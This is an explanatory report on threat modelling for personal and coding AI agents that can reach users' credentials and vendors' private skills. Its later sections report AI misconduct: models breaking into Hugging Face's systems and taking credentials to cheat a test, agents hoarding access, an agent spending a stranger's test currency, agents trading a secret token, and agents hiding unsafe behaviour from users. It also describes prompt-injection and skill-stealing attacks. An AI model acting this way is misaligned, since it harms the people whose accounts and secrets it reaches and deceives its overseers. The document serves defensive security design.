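# Threat modelling when a user's own AI agent may extract protected secrets

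## Threat models, and what a user's AI agent can reach

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools that let it read files, run programs, open web pages and log in to services. A user's agent does this for one person, with some or all of that person's access. It can therefore reach the user's own secrets, such as passwords and the keys to online accounts, and those of vendors that want to keep their private methods, prompts or code from paying customers. Threat modelling means writing down what a design has to protect, and from whom, before assessing whether the design works.

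Developers run coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code on their own laptops, and always-on personal agents are now on general sale. Meta launched Muse, which had a free tier from the start, on 8 September 2026. OpenAI announced Dots three weeks later. A Dot can connect to more than 4,000 apps, according to Tom's Guide in *Meta Muse vs ChatGPT Dots* (2026). Dots cost at least $100 a month until 2 December, when OpenAI opened them to subscribers paying $20 (Forlini, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, 2026). Both products act through the accounts the user connects. Each linked account makes the agent more capable but can also give it access to the user's email, calendar, files and browser sessions, according to Engadget in *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse*.

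### What a threat model states

Calling a system secure is meaningless without specifying from whom and against what. In *Secrets and Lies*, Bruce Schneier imagines a vendor selling a secure operating system. A hand grenade dropped on the processor would defeat it, and a video camera behind the keyboard or an infiltrator on the staff might too. These weaknesses don't make the operating system faulty. Its designers decided, knowingly or not, which attacks it would stop, and problems arise when they decide without thinking.

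The designers record that decision in a threat model. They list the assets (anything whose loss, copying or misuse would harm someone), the adversaries and what each can do, the assumptions behind the design, and the threats it does not cover. In *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations*, a guide for people who write internet standards, Rescorla and Korver (2003) describe an attacker by resources: information, computing power and control of the system. Someone who can only read network traffic can still capture an unencrypted password and log in with it later, but forging a message also requires the ability to write to the network. Rescorla and Korver treat exclusions as half the purpose of a threat model, since an attacker with enough dedication and money can break nearly any system.

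The draft *Threat Modeling Guide* (2026) from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, uses "adversary" for a source of danger to users, whether or not a particular person is behind it. An agent can therefore be an adversary without having any motive. The guide also draws trust boundaries between domains that are each under a single authority. Somebody checks the data or requests that cross a trust boundary, because the two sides do not deserve the same trust. A bank's login page, for example, sits on a trust boundary. For each threat, the designers choose whether to avoid it, reduce it, transfer it to someone else or accept it. The W3C asks them to accept out-of-scope threats openly, so that whoever builds on the design can see what remains to be done.

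A user's agent complicates the assumptions more than any of the other parts. Internet standards traditionally assume that the machines at each end of a connection have not been compromised and that the attacker has almost complete control of the channel between them. Rescorla and Korver call it extraordinarily difficult to protect anything once one of the end machines is compromised, though a designer can still limit the damage. A user's agent strains the assumption about the end machines even when nobody has broken in, because it works on one of them in the user's name and reads files there before any encryption is applied.

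The W3C's guide leaves attackers out of the system diagram. It argues that designers can describe their own system completely, whereas guesses about an attacker's limits can leave them open to attacks they did not foresee. This approach should suit user agents that may extract secrets, because an agent is a component and belongs in the diagram whether or not anyone suspects it. But the guide's worked example, a minimal threat model of the web, has only one element for the user. The guide notes that "automated software, including scripts and AI" may fill that role, and then treats the user as a black box. Because the person and the agent share that box, the model has no boundary between them and cannot show anything the agent takes from the person as a threat.

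### How an agent carries out a task

Two pieces of software share the work. The AI model produces text. Around it sits the harness, an ordinary program that runs the tools, holds the permissions and asks the user for approval. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets out the cycle for OpenAI's coding agent, and other agents work in much the same way:

1. The harness assembles a prompt from the user's request, some standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends it to the AI model, which usually runs on the provider's servers.
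2. The AI model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, for example to run a command that prints a file.
3. If it is a tool call, the harness runs it, after any permission check, and appends the output to the prompt.
4. The harness sends the longer prompt back, and the cycle repeats until the AI model returns a message for the user.

One request from the user can set off hundreds of tool calls. The AI model's context is the text available to it at a given moment, and this fills up as the agent works. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, Claude Code's context contains the conversation so far, the files the agent has read, the output of its commands, its instructions and any skills it has loaded. A skill is a package of instructions, scripts and reference files for one kind of task. Claude Code puts only a short description of each skill in the context at the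 start, and adds the full text when the agent uses the skill.

In Bolin's illustration, the AI model requests a project's README file, and the file's text is added to the prompt. If the model requested a settings file containing a password, the password would also enter the prompt and be sent to the provider. Claude Code would also save the password in a plaintext log on the user's disk, where it records every message and tool result so that the user can resume the session. Codex resends the whole conversation with each request, partly so that OpenAI's servers need not store it for customers who have asked for zero data retention. A secret that enters the conversation early is therefore sent repeatedly, at least until the harness replaces the conversation with a summary, which may also contain the secret.

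### Access inherited from the user

A harness is a program that the user starts, so the operating system gives it the user's permissions. Anthropic writes, "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too." Wiesen (2026), in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, writes that OpenAI's Codex also runs with a real user's permissions by default.

The usual restraint is a sandbox, in which the operating system runs the agent's commands with reduced permissions. Sandboxes for coding agents mostly restrict what the agent can write. In its default mode, Codex can write only inside the project folder but can read files almost anywhere. Claude Code's sandbox is optional and covers only shell commands, which are instructions run in a terminal. Anthropic warns in *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* that the default lets those commands read nearly the whole computer, including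 the standard locations for cloud keys and for the keys used to log in to remote machines. To block access to those files, the user has to list them.

The agent's broad read access is deliberate, at least at OpenAI. On Windows, Wiesen's team ended up running the agent's commands under a separate account so that firewall rules could target those commands. By default, one Windows account cannot read another's personal folder, so the engineers added a setup step to give the new account read access to the user's files. They had considered stricter containers, but Windows' native app sandbox suits programs whose exact needs are known in advance, and a coding agent's are not. A disposable virtual machine would have cut the agent off from the developer's actual code and tools.

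Network access starts out narrower. Limits on it matter more for secrets than limits on writing, because a stolen key does most of its harm once it leaves the machine. Commands that Codex runs have no network access by default, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, and Claude Code's sandbox asks the user before a command contacts a new domain. Users can lift these limits, and one Codex setting removes both the sandbox and the approval prompts. If Claude Code's sandbox cannot start, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs commands without it. The limits also do not cover the harness's own traffic to the model provider. The harness must send the agent's context to the model, so a key that the agent reads leaves the laptop even when network access is off, unless the user has set the harness to call a model on the same machine.

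Approval prompts are a weaker control than a sandbox. The harness decides whether to run a command based on its text, and in some modes a second AI model helps by checking whether the command looks safe. The operating system enforces a sandbox on the running program, so, as Anthropic points out, the limits hold even if an approved command does more than its name suggests.

Agents can be run without this access. In the cloud version of Codex, the agent works in an isolated container with no route to the user's own computer. Secrets the user has configured are present while the container installs its software, but OpenAI's system removes them before the agent starts. The drawback is that the agent can't work in the user's real environment, which Wiesen's team was trying to preserve.

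### Software that nobody can inspect beforehand

Older programs also ran with their user's access. On most computers, a word processor could have read keys stored in another folder. People tolerated this largely because a word processor is fixed code written for a particular purpose. A reviewer could examine it before anyone installed it and expect it to behave roughly the same way afterwards.

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) compares agents with Android phone apps. An app's developer picks permissions from a set list, the user sees them at installation, and an analyst can study the code to find out whether the app needs them. With an agent, there is no app or app developer, only a request in plain language. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to comment on issue 745, an entry in a project's list of tasks and faults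 on the code-hosting site GitLab, to say that the work is done. The agent needs permission only to open that issue and write in its comment box, with no access to anything else on the site or in the user's browser session, but nobody could have specified this before the request arrived. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the permission should change. The harness can wipe the context first, which is safe but discards what the agent has learned. Otherwise, it has to work out the new permission while the context contains text from strangers.

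Inspecting the AI model instead of the program does not solve the problem, because the same prompt can produce different output on different runs. Training a model never to do something gives only a probability that it won't, and that probability changes with the input. Security engineers try to rest a design on a small trusted computing base, the set of parts that must behave correctly for the rest to be safe. Processors, for instance, have a setting that stops them from executing data as if it were a program, and it works every time. Christodorescu and colleagues ask what anyone could build on that setting if it worked only with some probability. A guard that correctly refuses 99% of the time leaves 1% for an attacker to exploit, and the researchers doubt that provable defences are possible on such a base.

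Agents also take in new instructions while they work. For example, an agent has to read a tool's documentation and adjust its behaviour to match. This openness allows prompt injection, in which an agent treats an outsider's text as an instruction. Christodorescu and colleagues compare the way agents take in instructions to the way web pages load extra code from elsewhere as they run. Browsers can manage the risk because each script usually comes from a known address and runs in a sandbox. But the origin of an agent's instructions is hard to establish, and any separation between them is at best probabilistic.

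This argument applies only in part, because the harness and sandbox are still ordinary code, and OpenAI publishes the harness for Codex. A reviewer can check in advance that the agent's commands cannot write outside the project folder, but not which readable files the agent will open or what it will put in its answer. Any firm assurance about those has to come from limits on what the agent can reach, and the default limits on reading are very loose.

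### The running example

A developer, for example, might use a coding agent of this kind on a laptop that holds two credentials, values that prove the right to use a service. One is a token for the team's code repository, and the other is a key to the cloud account that runs the team's servers. Both are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has a copy.

The developer also pays a consultancy for a code-review skill, which is stored on the laptop as an ordinary folder of files. The skill comes with a licence key that proves the subscription and with the consultancy's real product, a private written method that its own reviewers use to find faults in code.

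| Party | Part in the example | Position at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Owns the laptop and gives the agent its tasks | Can open everything on the laptop, including the skill's files |
| Consultancy | Wrote the skill and sells it | Has no control over the laptop |
| Model provider | Runs the AI model on its servers | Receives everything that enters the context |
| Outsider | Anyone else | Has no account on the laptop, but can write text that the agent may come across |

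Suppose the developer asks for a review of the day's changes. The harness loads the skill, adds the method to the context alongside the developer's code, and sends the context to the provider. The AI model then requests commands, perhaps to run the tests or open a settings file, and the harness runs them with the developer's access. Under the default settings, nothing in this process stops the agent from reading the repository token or the cloud key, so whether it reads them depends on what the AI model requests.

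The agent needs to read only some of these secrets. It can review code without seeing the cloud key, so a design could hide the key without affecting the review. But it has to read the method to apply it, and it does so on behalf of the developer, one of the people the consultancy wants to keep the method from.

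## Which secrets need protection, and from whom

The secrets on the developer's laptop belong to different people, who want to keep them from different parties. Three threat models for agents sort assets by kind but not by owner. *OpenClaw PRISM* (2026), a design for a security layer around an agent, names five classes: hidden instructions, the privilege to run tools, local configuration files, secret material such as tokens, and audit records. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, lists sensitive data, credentials, the machine the agent runs on and the integrity of the agent's behaviour. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), which deals with agents that administer clusters of servers, gives a similar list and adds the agent's memory. These lists work well enough when a single organisation owns everything and the attacker comes from outside, but they would not show that the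 consultancy has to guard its method against its own customer.

### Classes of asset

Here, a secret's owner is whoever is harmed if it leaks. The design also depends on whether the user may read the secret or only use it, whether the owner can replace it after a leak, and whether ordinary use reveals it.

| Asset | Usual owner | May the user read it? | Can the owner replace it after a leak? | Does ordinary use reveal it? |
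|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials | The user or the user's employer | Usually, though using them is enough | Yes, by revoking the old one | To the service, and to the agent if it handles the value |
| Private data | The person or firm it concerns | Usually | No | Yes, whenever a task needs it |
| Written methods (skills, prompts, procedures) | The vendor that wrote them | Often only use them | No | To the AI model in full, and to others in part through its work |
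| Program code | The vendor | Often only run it | No, though a new version may make the old one less useful | Its behaviour, but not its source text |
| Model weights | The model's developer | Usually only use them | No, a stolen copy keeps working | No, but the answers can train an imitation |
| Message protocols | Whoever runs the service | They should be able to | Yes, but every participant has to change | Yes, to both ends |
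| Authority to act | The user or the user's employer | There is nothing to read | The owner can withdraw it, but not always undo what someone did with it | Ordinary use exercises it |

Some items belong in more than one class. In *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), an agent's credentials include the API keys that let a program call another company's service, the session tokens that keep a user logged in, and the one-time passwords that arrive by email. An inbox therefore holds credentials as well as private data. It also receives password-reset links, and anyone who opens one before it expires can set a new password, according to the W3C's *Good Practices for Capability URLs*.

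Private data is often about people who have never installed an agent. For example, server logs on a user's laptop may contain customers' names. The W3C's threat modelling guide recommends that designers work out how a technology could harm people who don't use it.

*When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) puts two vendor secrets under a single goal, "model confidentiality": an AI model's weights (the learned numbers that make it up) and its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before the user's request). This grouping suits the paper's subject, hardware that hides a running model from the cloud company hosting it, but fits a user's agent less well. The model can repeat a system prompt to the user because the prompt is text in its context, and the consultancy's method has the same weakness. The weights never enter the context, so the model cannot simply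 print them.

Authority to act is an ability rather than information. *OpenClaw PRISM* describes it as being able to invoke tools, reach particular network destinations or do anything else whose effects go beyond text. The developer's agent may have this authority without seeing a key, because the command-line programs for cloud services generally find the key themselves.

### Copying, use and inference

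Copying is the familiar way to lose a secret. If the agent pastes the repository token into a public bug report, anyone who reads the report can download the team's code until somebody revokes the token.

Someone can also misuse a secret without seeing it. In cross-site request forgery, a malicious page makes a visitor's browser send a request to a site where the visitor is logged in. The browser attaches the login cookie automatically and the site carries out the request, but the malicious page never learns the cookie's value. An agent could similarly run a command that deletes the team's servers while the cloud program supplies the key. A credential broker, a separate program that adds the key to requests so that the agent never holds it, stops the agent from copying the key but not from misusing it. The cloud service receives a valid request from the right account, so the audit records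 may be the only sign that something went wrong. That is a good reason to count those records as an asset, as *OpenClaw PRISM* and *Containing the Autonomous Operator* both do.

An outsider may not need the secret itself if they can build a working equivalent from its visible effects. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes campaigns by three AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, to reproduce the abilities of its Claude models. The campaigns generated over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Distillation means training one model on another's answers, so it doesn't require copying the weights from Anthropic's servers. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gave early evidence that new methods had cut the data harvested in this way by around 90 to 99%. A cut of that size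 makes imitation slower and more expensive, but a company that sells answers probably can't reach 100%.

Written methods have the same problem on a smaller scale. *Agent Skills Matter* (2026) describes how to infer hidden skills from the steps an agent takes on ordinary tasks. The attacks in *Black-Box Skill Stealing Attack from Proprietary LLM Agents* (2026) often recovered or reconstructed a skill within a few attempts.

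Copying and inference both count as extraction, because somebody ends up with the secret or with something that works equally well. Using a secret through an intermediary is not extraction, so a design that stops extraction can still leave the owner open to misuse. Hiding a secret's text can also leave it open to inference.

### What an owner can recover after a leak

If the repository token leaks, the developer can revoke it, which makes any copies useless, and create another. The consultancy has no such remedy for its method, because the method's value lies in its content, which cannot be made secret again once competitors have read it.

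US trade secret law is similar. The Ninth Circuit's *Trade Secret—Defined*, a model jury instruction from a federal appeals court, sets three conditions: the information must actually be secret, its owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep it so, and it must derive economic value from being secret. A method that becomes generally known no longer meets the first condition. The law also allows some inference, since the U.S. Code (2021) excludes reverse engineering and independent derivation from the "improper means" of acquiring a trade secret.

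How trade-secret law applies to text that an AI model may repeat on request is unsettled. OpenEvidence, which runs a medical search platform, accused its competitor Pathway Medical of using crafted prompts to obtain the platform's instructions. Pathway argued in June 2025 that doing this through a public interface is lawful reverse engineering, according to JD Supra's *Defending the Algorithm*. In a separate suit against another rival, Doximity, OpenEvidence dropped its trade-secret claims, and a judge allowed its claims of computer fraud, breach of contract and unjust enrichment to proceed, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence, Doximity Advance Dispute Over AI Platform Access*.

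Companies that want protection for AI-related secrets have compared them to ordinary software. *Trade Secrets 2026* (Gershenson and Pope, 2026) notes that the source code of a compiled program can remain a trade secret after the program goes on sale. The comparison looks weak for the consultancy, because compiled software reaches the buyer as machine instructions that are hard to read, whereas the review skill is a folder of plain text. The consultancy's contract with the developer may protect the method better than anything the consultancy can install on the laptop.

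### Kerckhoffs's principle

Cryptographers have a long-standing rule about which parts of a system should need to stay secret. Auguste Kerckhoffs's *La cryptographie militaire* (1883) set six requirements for a cipher that many army commanders would share indefinitely. The second is that the system must not require secrecy, so that it can fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. The third is that correspondents must be able to remember the key without written notes and change it when they like.

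Kerckhoffs meant the secrecy of the tables, code dictionaries and mechanical devices, not the key. An army has to give this equipment to many people, and even if all of them are honest, the enemy may capture a copy in any battle where one of them fights. Kerckhoffs therefore wanted the war ministry to give up secret methods altogether and accept only a system that military schools could teach openly and neighbouring countries could copy.

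Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, concludes more generally that any secret is a potential source of failure, so a system should have as few as possible and make them easy to replace. The mathematician Claude Shannon later restated Kerckhoffs' principle as "the enemy knows the system". The principle requires designers to assume that the enemy already has everything except the key, but not to publish anything.

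The principle applies differently to the two things people call a protocol. One is a set of rules for exchanging messages between two systems, such as the rules for logging the laptop in to the cloud service. A protocol of this kind is badly designed if it is safe only while its rules are unknown. Every customer's computer has to follow the rules, so a customer's agent may be able to work them out by reading the program or recording the messages. The service would then have to change the rules for all its customers at once. A better design has rules that can be public and a separate key for each customer, so that one customer can replace a key without affecting the others.

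The other kind of protocol is a written procedure for doing a task, such as the consultancy's review method. The method is itself the secret, and it has commercial value because competitors do not know it. Kerckhoffs's principle is no argument for publishing it, since publication would leave no separate key to protect. His point about numbers still applies, because a method on every subscriber's laptop can leak from any of them. Petitcolas's version also advises against this kind of secret, since nobody can replace it once it leaks. The consultancy should at least avoid making anything else depend on the method's secrecy, such as the check that a customer has paid.

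### When an address is the only protection

It is less obvious how to apply the principle to a private interface protected only by the secrecy of its web address. Suppose the consultancy's skill sends code to a scoring service that has no login because the consultancy assumes nobody else knows the address.

An outsider could guess an address that is just the company's name followed by "scoring", so a service with such an address fails Kerckhoffs's test. A long random value in the address is in effect a key. The W3C calls an address like this a capability URL and recommends at least 120 bits of randomness. Someone guessing a billion addresses a second would need about 20 billion billion years, on average, to find it. The consultancy could publish everything else about the service, and it could replace the address after a leak.

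The random address therefore passes in principle, but web software does not generally treat addresses as secret. Browsers keep them in their history, and servers write them to logs. A browser can also send a page's address to another site in the Referer header, which records where a visitor came from. Some browsers send addresses to their makers to check for fraudulent sites. An agent also sends the model provider any address it reads in a skill's files. Replacing the address is awkward if all customers share it, because revoking it cuts them all off, although the consultancy could give each customer a different one.

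In 2014, commenters on a W3C draft disagreed about whether web addresses should be used as secrets. *Comments on "Good Practices for Capability URLs" FPWD* argues that the web is not designed to keep addresses secret and that encouraging people to use them as secrets is a mistake. The draft warned that such addresses are secure only in tightly controlled circumstances. Meijer replied in another comment that this warning would be more convincing if it were about passwords or cookies. An address may open only one document, and making someone log in again with a full password to renew it can be riskier than leaving it valid.

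Meijer is right that a narrow secret does less harm than a broad one. But the objection to secret addresses seems stronger when a user's agent handles them, because it may copy an address into prompts, logs and reports. The scoring service would be better off with a separate key for each customer, sent outside the address, because software is more likely to treat it as a secret there.

A value can also become a credential long after its owner has published it. For over a decade, Google told developers that certain API keys, for services such as Google Maps, were not secrets and could appear in the code of public web pages. These keys mainly identified a project for billing. In February 2026, Leon's *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules* showed that enabling Google's Gemini AI service for a project also made the project's existing unrestricted keys work for Gemini.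 Anyone who copied such a key from a web page could read files the owner had uploaded to Gemini and run up charges on the account. A search of a large public archive of web pages from November 2025 found 2,863 live keys with this problem, some of them Google's own. Google at first considered the behaviour intended, but later classified it as a bug and began blocking exposed keys from Gemini. An asset list drawn up when developers published these keys would have correctly left them out, but would have become wrong when Gemini was enabled, even though the keys had not changed.

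### Long-lived keys in agents' configuration files

Somebody has to do the work of replacing a key. Kerckhoffs called the ability to change keys essential but a deceptive advantage, because an army could not rely on changing them during a long campaign. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that replacement is also unreliable for the keys agents use.

Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a public standard. Some of those tools can use OAuth, a login system that issues short-lived credentials with limited scope, but many need a long-lived API key because the services behind them do not support OAuth. *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (Trail of Bits, 2025) reports that this key often ends up in a configuration file, including with the official MCP connectors for Google Maps, GitLab and the Postgres database.

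In September 2026, the company Hush Security reported on about 82,000 such files. Its researchers had searched public repositories on the code-hosting site GitHub for the configuration filenames that major coding agents use. They then classified every credential slot, meaning each place where a file supplies a credential, by how it was filled. Help Net Security's *Hardcoded MCP credentials found in public GitHub files* gives the main results:

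- 12% of credential slots held a literal credential. Others held a placeholder, a reference to a value stored elsewhere, or nothing.
- 80% of the credentials with a defined expiry policy did not expire by default.
- 53% of the credentials whose scope the researchers could classify gave access to a whole organisation, account, workspace or database.
- 24% of the literal credentials were of types that have broad scope and, by design, never expire.

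The researchers did not try to log in with any of the credentials, so owners may already have revoked some of them. Hush treats its figures as lower bounds, partly because GitHub's search leaves out copied repositories and caps the number of results per query. The study covered only public files, and the rate on private laptops may be higher or lower. The 12% is a share of slots, so it does not mean that 12% of files or developers exposed a key.

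Deleting a secret from a file does not help much, because earlier versions can still contain it. Hush looked at earlier versions of 7,681 configurations and found 243, about 3%, in which someone had deleted a secret from the current file but left it in the history. Only revoking the credential ends the exposure, and owners often do not. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) retested credentials that had been valid in 2022 and found that more than 64% still worked in January 2026.

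An owner's ability to revoke a credential is a weak reason to put it near the bottom of an asset ranking. A leaked key does harm until it expires or somebody revokes it, and most of the keys with a known policy in Hush's sample had no default expiry. The ranking should consider what a key opens and how long it works, as well as whether the owner could replace it.

### The four secrets on the developer's laptop

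On that basis, the cloud key ranks first, assuming it covers the whole account and does not expire. A thief could use it to copy customers' data and delete servers, and revoking the key would not undo either. If the key worked on only one server and for only one hour, it would rank below the repository token.

The method comes second because its owner cannot replace it and the agent must read it to do the review. The repository token gives access to the team's code, which is serious, but the team can revoke the token and restore altered code from earlier versions. The licence key matters least because a leak would mainly let someone use the skill without paying.

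This order depends on a judgement about how to weigh harm to one owner against harm to another. The consultancy would rank its method first and might not care about the cloud key.

| Rank | Secret | Owner | Whom to keep it from | Must the agent read it? | After a leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cloud key | The developer's team | Outsiders, the model provider and the agent | No, and a code review does not need it | The team can revoke it, but cannot recall copied data and may not recover deleted servers |
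| 2 | Review method | The consultancy | Competitors, other outsiders and, as far as possible, the developer | Yes | The consultancy cannot make it secret again |
| 3 | Repository token | The developer's team | Outsiders, the model provider and the agent | No, other software can present it | The team can revoke it and restore altered code, but cannot recall copied code |
| 4 | Licence key | Mainly the consultancy | Anyone who has not paid | No, other software can present it | The consultancy can cancel it and issue another |

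## Four ways to describe the user's agent as an adversary

The developer's team wants to keep the cloud key from the agent because the key could leak through it. The agent might leak the key by mistake, or a stranger might trick it into doing so. The developer might also tell the agent to take a secret that belongs to someone else, or the agent might even take one for a purpose that nobody gave it. A defence that works against one of these adversaries may not work against another.

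| Description | Who wants the secret out | What that party controls | Example on the developer's laptop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erring agent | Nobody | Nothing | The agent pastes the repository token into a public bug report |
| Steered agent | An outsider | Some of the text the agent reads | A web page contains text that leads the agent to send the cloud key to a stranger |
| User-directed agent | The user | The requests, the laptop and the harness's settings | The developer has the agent write out the consultancy's method for a friend who has not paid |
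| Agent with its own aim | No person, only the AI model | The model's output, and through it every tool the harness allows | The agent keeps the cloud key to run servers for a purpose the developer never set |

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous: overeagerness, honest mistakes, prompt injection and a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues a goal of its own. The first two describe an erring agent. An overeager agent understands the user's goal but goes further than the user would approve, for example by using a credential it found. The list omits the user-directed agent, which is the consultancy's main worry. That omission makes sense for a feature that protects users.

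The descriptions differ most in whether the defender can rely on the user. If the agent is erring or steered, the user is on the defender's side and can refuse a bad request. But Anthropic reports that users accept 93% of Claude Code's approval prompts and pay less attention to them over time, so this protection is limited. Approval prompts are useless against a user-directed agent, because the user would approve the copying. The user can also change the harness's settings or read the method in the agent's logs.

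An erring agent is not trying to evade anyone, so a clear rule or warning may be enough to stop it. But designers should not count on the agent to report its own errors. In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) simulated ordinary faults such as missing files and saw unsafe behaviour in 64.9% of runs. In half of those runs, the agent did not tell the user.

Whether an agent has an aim of its own is harder to judge. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and took credentials, mainly to cheat on a security test. Ó hÉigeartaigh, an expert quoted by Fortune (2026), saw no sign that the models were scheming, that is, pretending to pursue their assigned goal while pursuing another. A month later, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) added that some agents had stopped working on their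 own tasks and begun gathering access and credentials for the group. That looks closer to a separate aim, although it grew out of the assigned test.

Other cases are also borderline. An OpenAI model that needed test currency for a coding task spent some from a stranger's account, according to Engadget's *An OpenAI research agent 'stole' test Ethereum to finish a coding task*. It was still doing the assigned task, so it counts here as an erring agent, though an extreme one. In 15% of trials in an experiment by the company AE Studio, agents gave a secret token to other agents in return for help, according to TechRadar's *Replacement threat drives AI agents to execute unauthorized scripts*. Both the other agents' offer and the pressure to finish their own task steered them.

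### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can execute, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. Tymshare also let the compiler write in its own folder, where it recorded usage statistics. The company's billing file was in the same folder. One customer named the billing file for the debugging output. The customer didn't have permission to write there, but the compiler did, so the operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing records.

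Hardy could not find the fault in the code that wrote the output, which had been correct until Tymshare gave the compiler its extra permission. Checking for the billing file's name would have left other sensitive files exposed, and banning writes to the whole folder would have blocked people with a good reason to write there. In Hardy's view, the fundamental problem was that the compiler served "two masters", the customer and the company, and had no way to specify whose authority to use for each file.

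Tymshare added a way for a program to switch between two authorities, but some programs turned out to need more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and carry the permission to use it. The customer would have had to pass the compiler a capability for the output file, and could not have passed one for the billing file without having it. Rajani, Garg and Rezk later proved that capabilities are fundamentally different from ordinary access control, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*.

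The steered agent is a confused deputy, because an outsider with no right to use the cloud key writes text that leads the agent to use the developer's right on the outsider's behalf. The attacker in Hardy's story was the program's own customer, so the story matches some user-directed agents even more closely. If the consultancy ran a review agent on its own servers, a customer who got that agent to recite the method would be doing what the Tymshare customer did to the compiler. On the laptop, the agent gives the developer no extra authority, because the developer can already open the skill's folder. The idea does not fit the other two descriptions, because an erring agent misuses the developer's authority while working for the developer, and an agent with its own aim is not confused about whom it serves.

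In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C calls AI models "inherently confusable" deputies. Unlike a compiler, which engineers can repair, an AI model has nothing inside it that reliably separates instructions from data. Capabilities would therefore not protect the cloud key if the agent already held a capability for it, because the stranger's text could lead the agent to use it. They would help if the harness gave the agent only the capabilities a code review needs.

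David C recommends a stricter rule, that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. An agent that opened a stranger's web page would then have only a stranger's access. This would keep it from reaching the cloud key, but also from editing the developer's code until the harness cleared the page from its context.

### Harm to the agent's owner

Many tests of agent safety measure whether an agent will help a criminal to harm someone else. *Owner-Harm* (Zhang and Jiang, April 2026) argues that these tests overlook agents that harm whoever deployed them. It defines the owner as the party that deploys the agent, grants it access to resources and is accountable for what it does. In the running example, the owner is the developer or the developer's team, not the consultancy, even though the consultancy owns the method.

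Their definition of harm compares two states of the world. Let U(s) be the value of state s to the owner. A series of actions that turns the starting state s₀ into s′ causes owner-harm if U(s′) < U(s₀) and at least one of the actions is a cause of the change. The harm is direct if the agent is its proximate, or immediate, cause. It is indirect if an adversary manipulated the agent into the actions, as in prompt injection. Zhang and Jiang list eight categories:

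| Category | What the agent does | Example for the developer's team |
|---|---|---|
| Credential leak | Gives away passwords, keys or tokens | Prints the repository token in a public bug report |
| Infrastructure exposure | Weakens or reveals network and cloud settings | Opens the team's database to the internet |
| Privacy exposure | Sends personal or confidential data to the wrong party | Emails a server log with customers' names to a stranger |
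| Inner circle leak | Reveals sensitive business relationships or plans | Names an unannounced partner in public code |
| Asset destruction | Irreversibly deletes or corrupts data | Deletes the team's servers |
| Exfiltration via tools | Smuggles data out through a tool it is allowed to use | Hides the cloud key in an ordinary web request |
| Hijacking | Comes under an adversary's lasting control | Keeps following a stranger's instruction saved in its memory |
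| Unauthorized autonomy | Takes a consequential step without the required approval | Releases new code to customers unasked |

The categories sort harm by its result, so they do not identify the adversary. A credential leak, for example, can come from an erring agent or a steered one. The categories also omit a developer who directs the agent to copy the consultancy's method, because someone other than the owner bears the loss. The formula would not count a leaked repository token if the agent's work was valuable enough to leave the owner better off than at the start. Comparing the outcome with the same work done without the leak would fix this.

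Zhang and Jiang tested a safety system called Nous, which combines 46 fixed rules, an AI model that judges actions, and a final check on files and sequences of commands. On AgentHarm, a set of requests for generic crimes such as fraud and harassment, Nous caught all 176 harmful requests and blocked none of the 176 harmless ones. On AgentDojo, which uses planted text to make an agent do things such as transfer money, it caught 4 of 27 injection tasks (14.8%). Because there were so few tasks, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 5.9% to 32.5%.

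Zhang and Jiang ran a control experiment to test whether Nous failed because harm to owners is harder to recognise. They gave both sets to a general-purpose AI model with a short instruction and no special preparation, and it caught 62.7% of the AgentHarm requests and 59.3% of the injection tasks. Because these rates were so close, they trace Nous's failure mainly to its fixed rules, which they had derived from AgentHarm's tools, such as shell commands and file reads. The rules did not cover the tools that AgentDojo's agents use to send money and email.

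The control was not an exact comparison, because for the injection tasks the general-purpose model read a description of the attacker's goal instead of the agent's tool call. A guard in real use may see only a payment that looks like any other. The model also flagged 16% of AgentHarm's harmless requests.

These results are stronger evidence that rules written for particular tools fail on new ones than that harm to owners needs its own threat model. The case for that threat model rests on a simpler argument, that a guard that sees only an email being forwarded to an outside address cannot tell whether the owner trusts the recipient, and so whether the action is harmful. Supplying the missing context is also difficult. When Zhang and Jiang added the user's goal to Nous as plain text, it caught only one of 12 tasks (8.3%) in a small pilot.

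### An agent with no more access than its user

A service can also give up on judging the agent's actions and limit its access instead. Eini, in *AI Agents Security*, published on the site of the database company RavenDB, argues for this approach. The reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. People can talk an AI model out of its instructions, so a service cannot rely on the model to refuse.
2. The service can treat the agent as an outsider with exactly the access of the user it represents, even if the service's own developers built it.
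3. The agent can change things only through the service's ordinary interface, which applies the same checks as for any user.
4. Whatever anyone persuades the agent to do is therefore something the user could have done already.
5. If the user did the persuading, the consequences fall on that same user.

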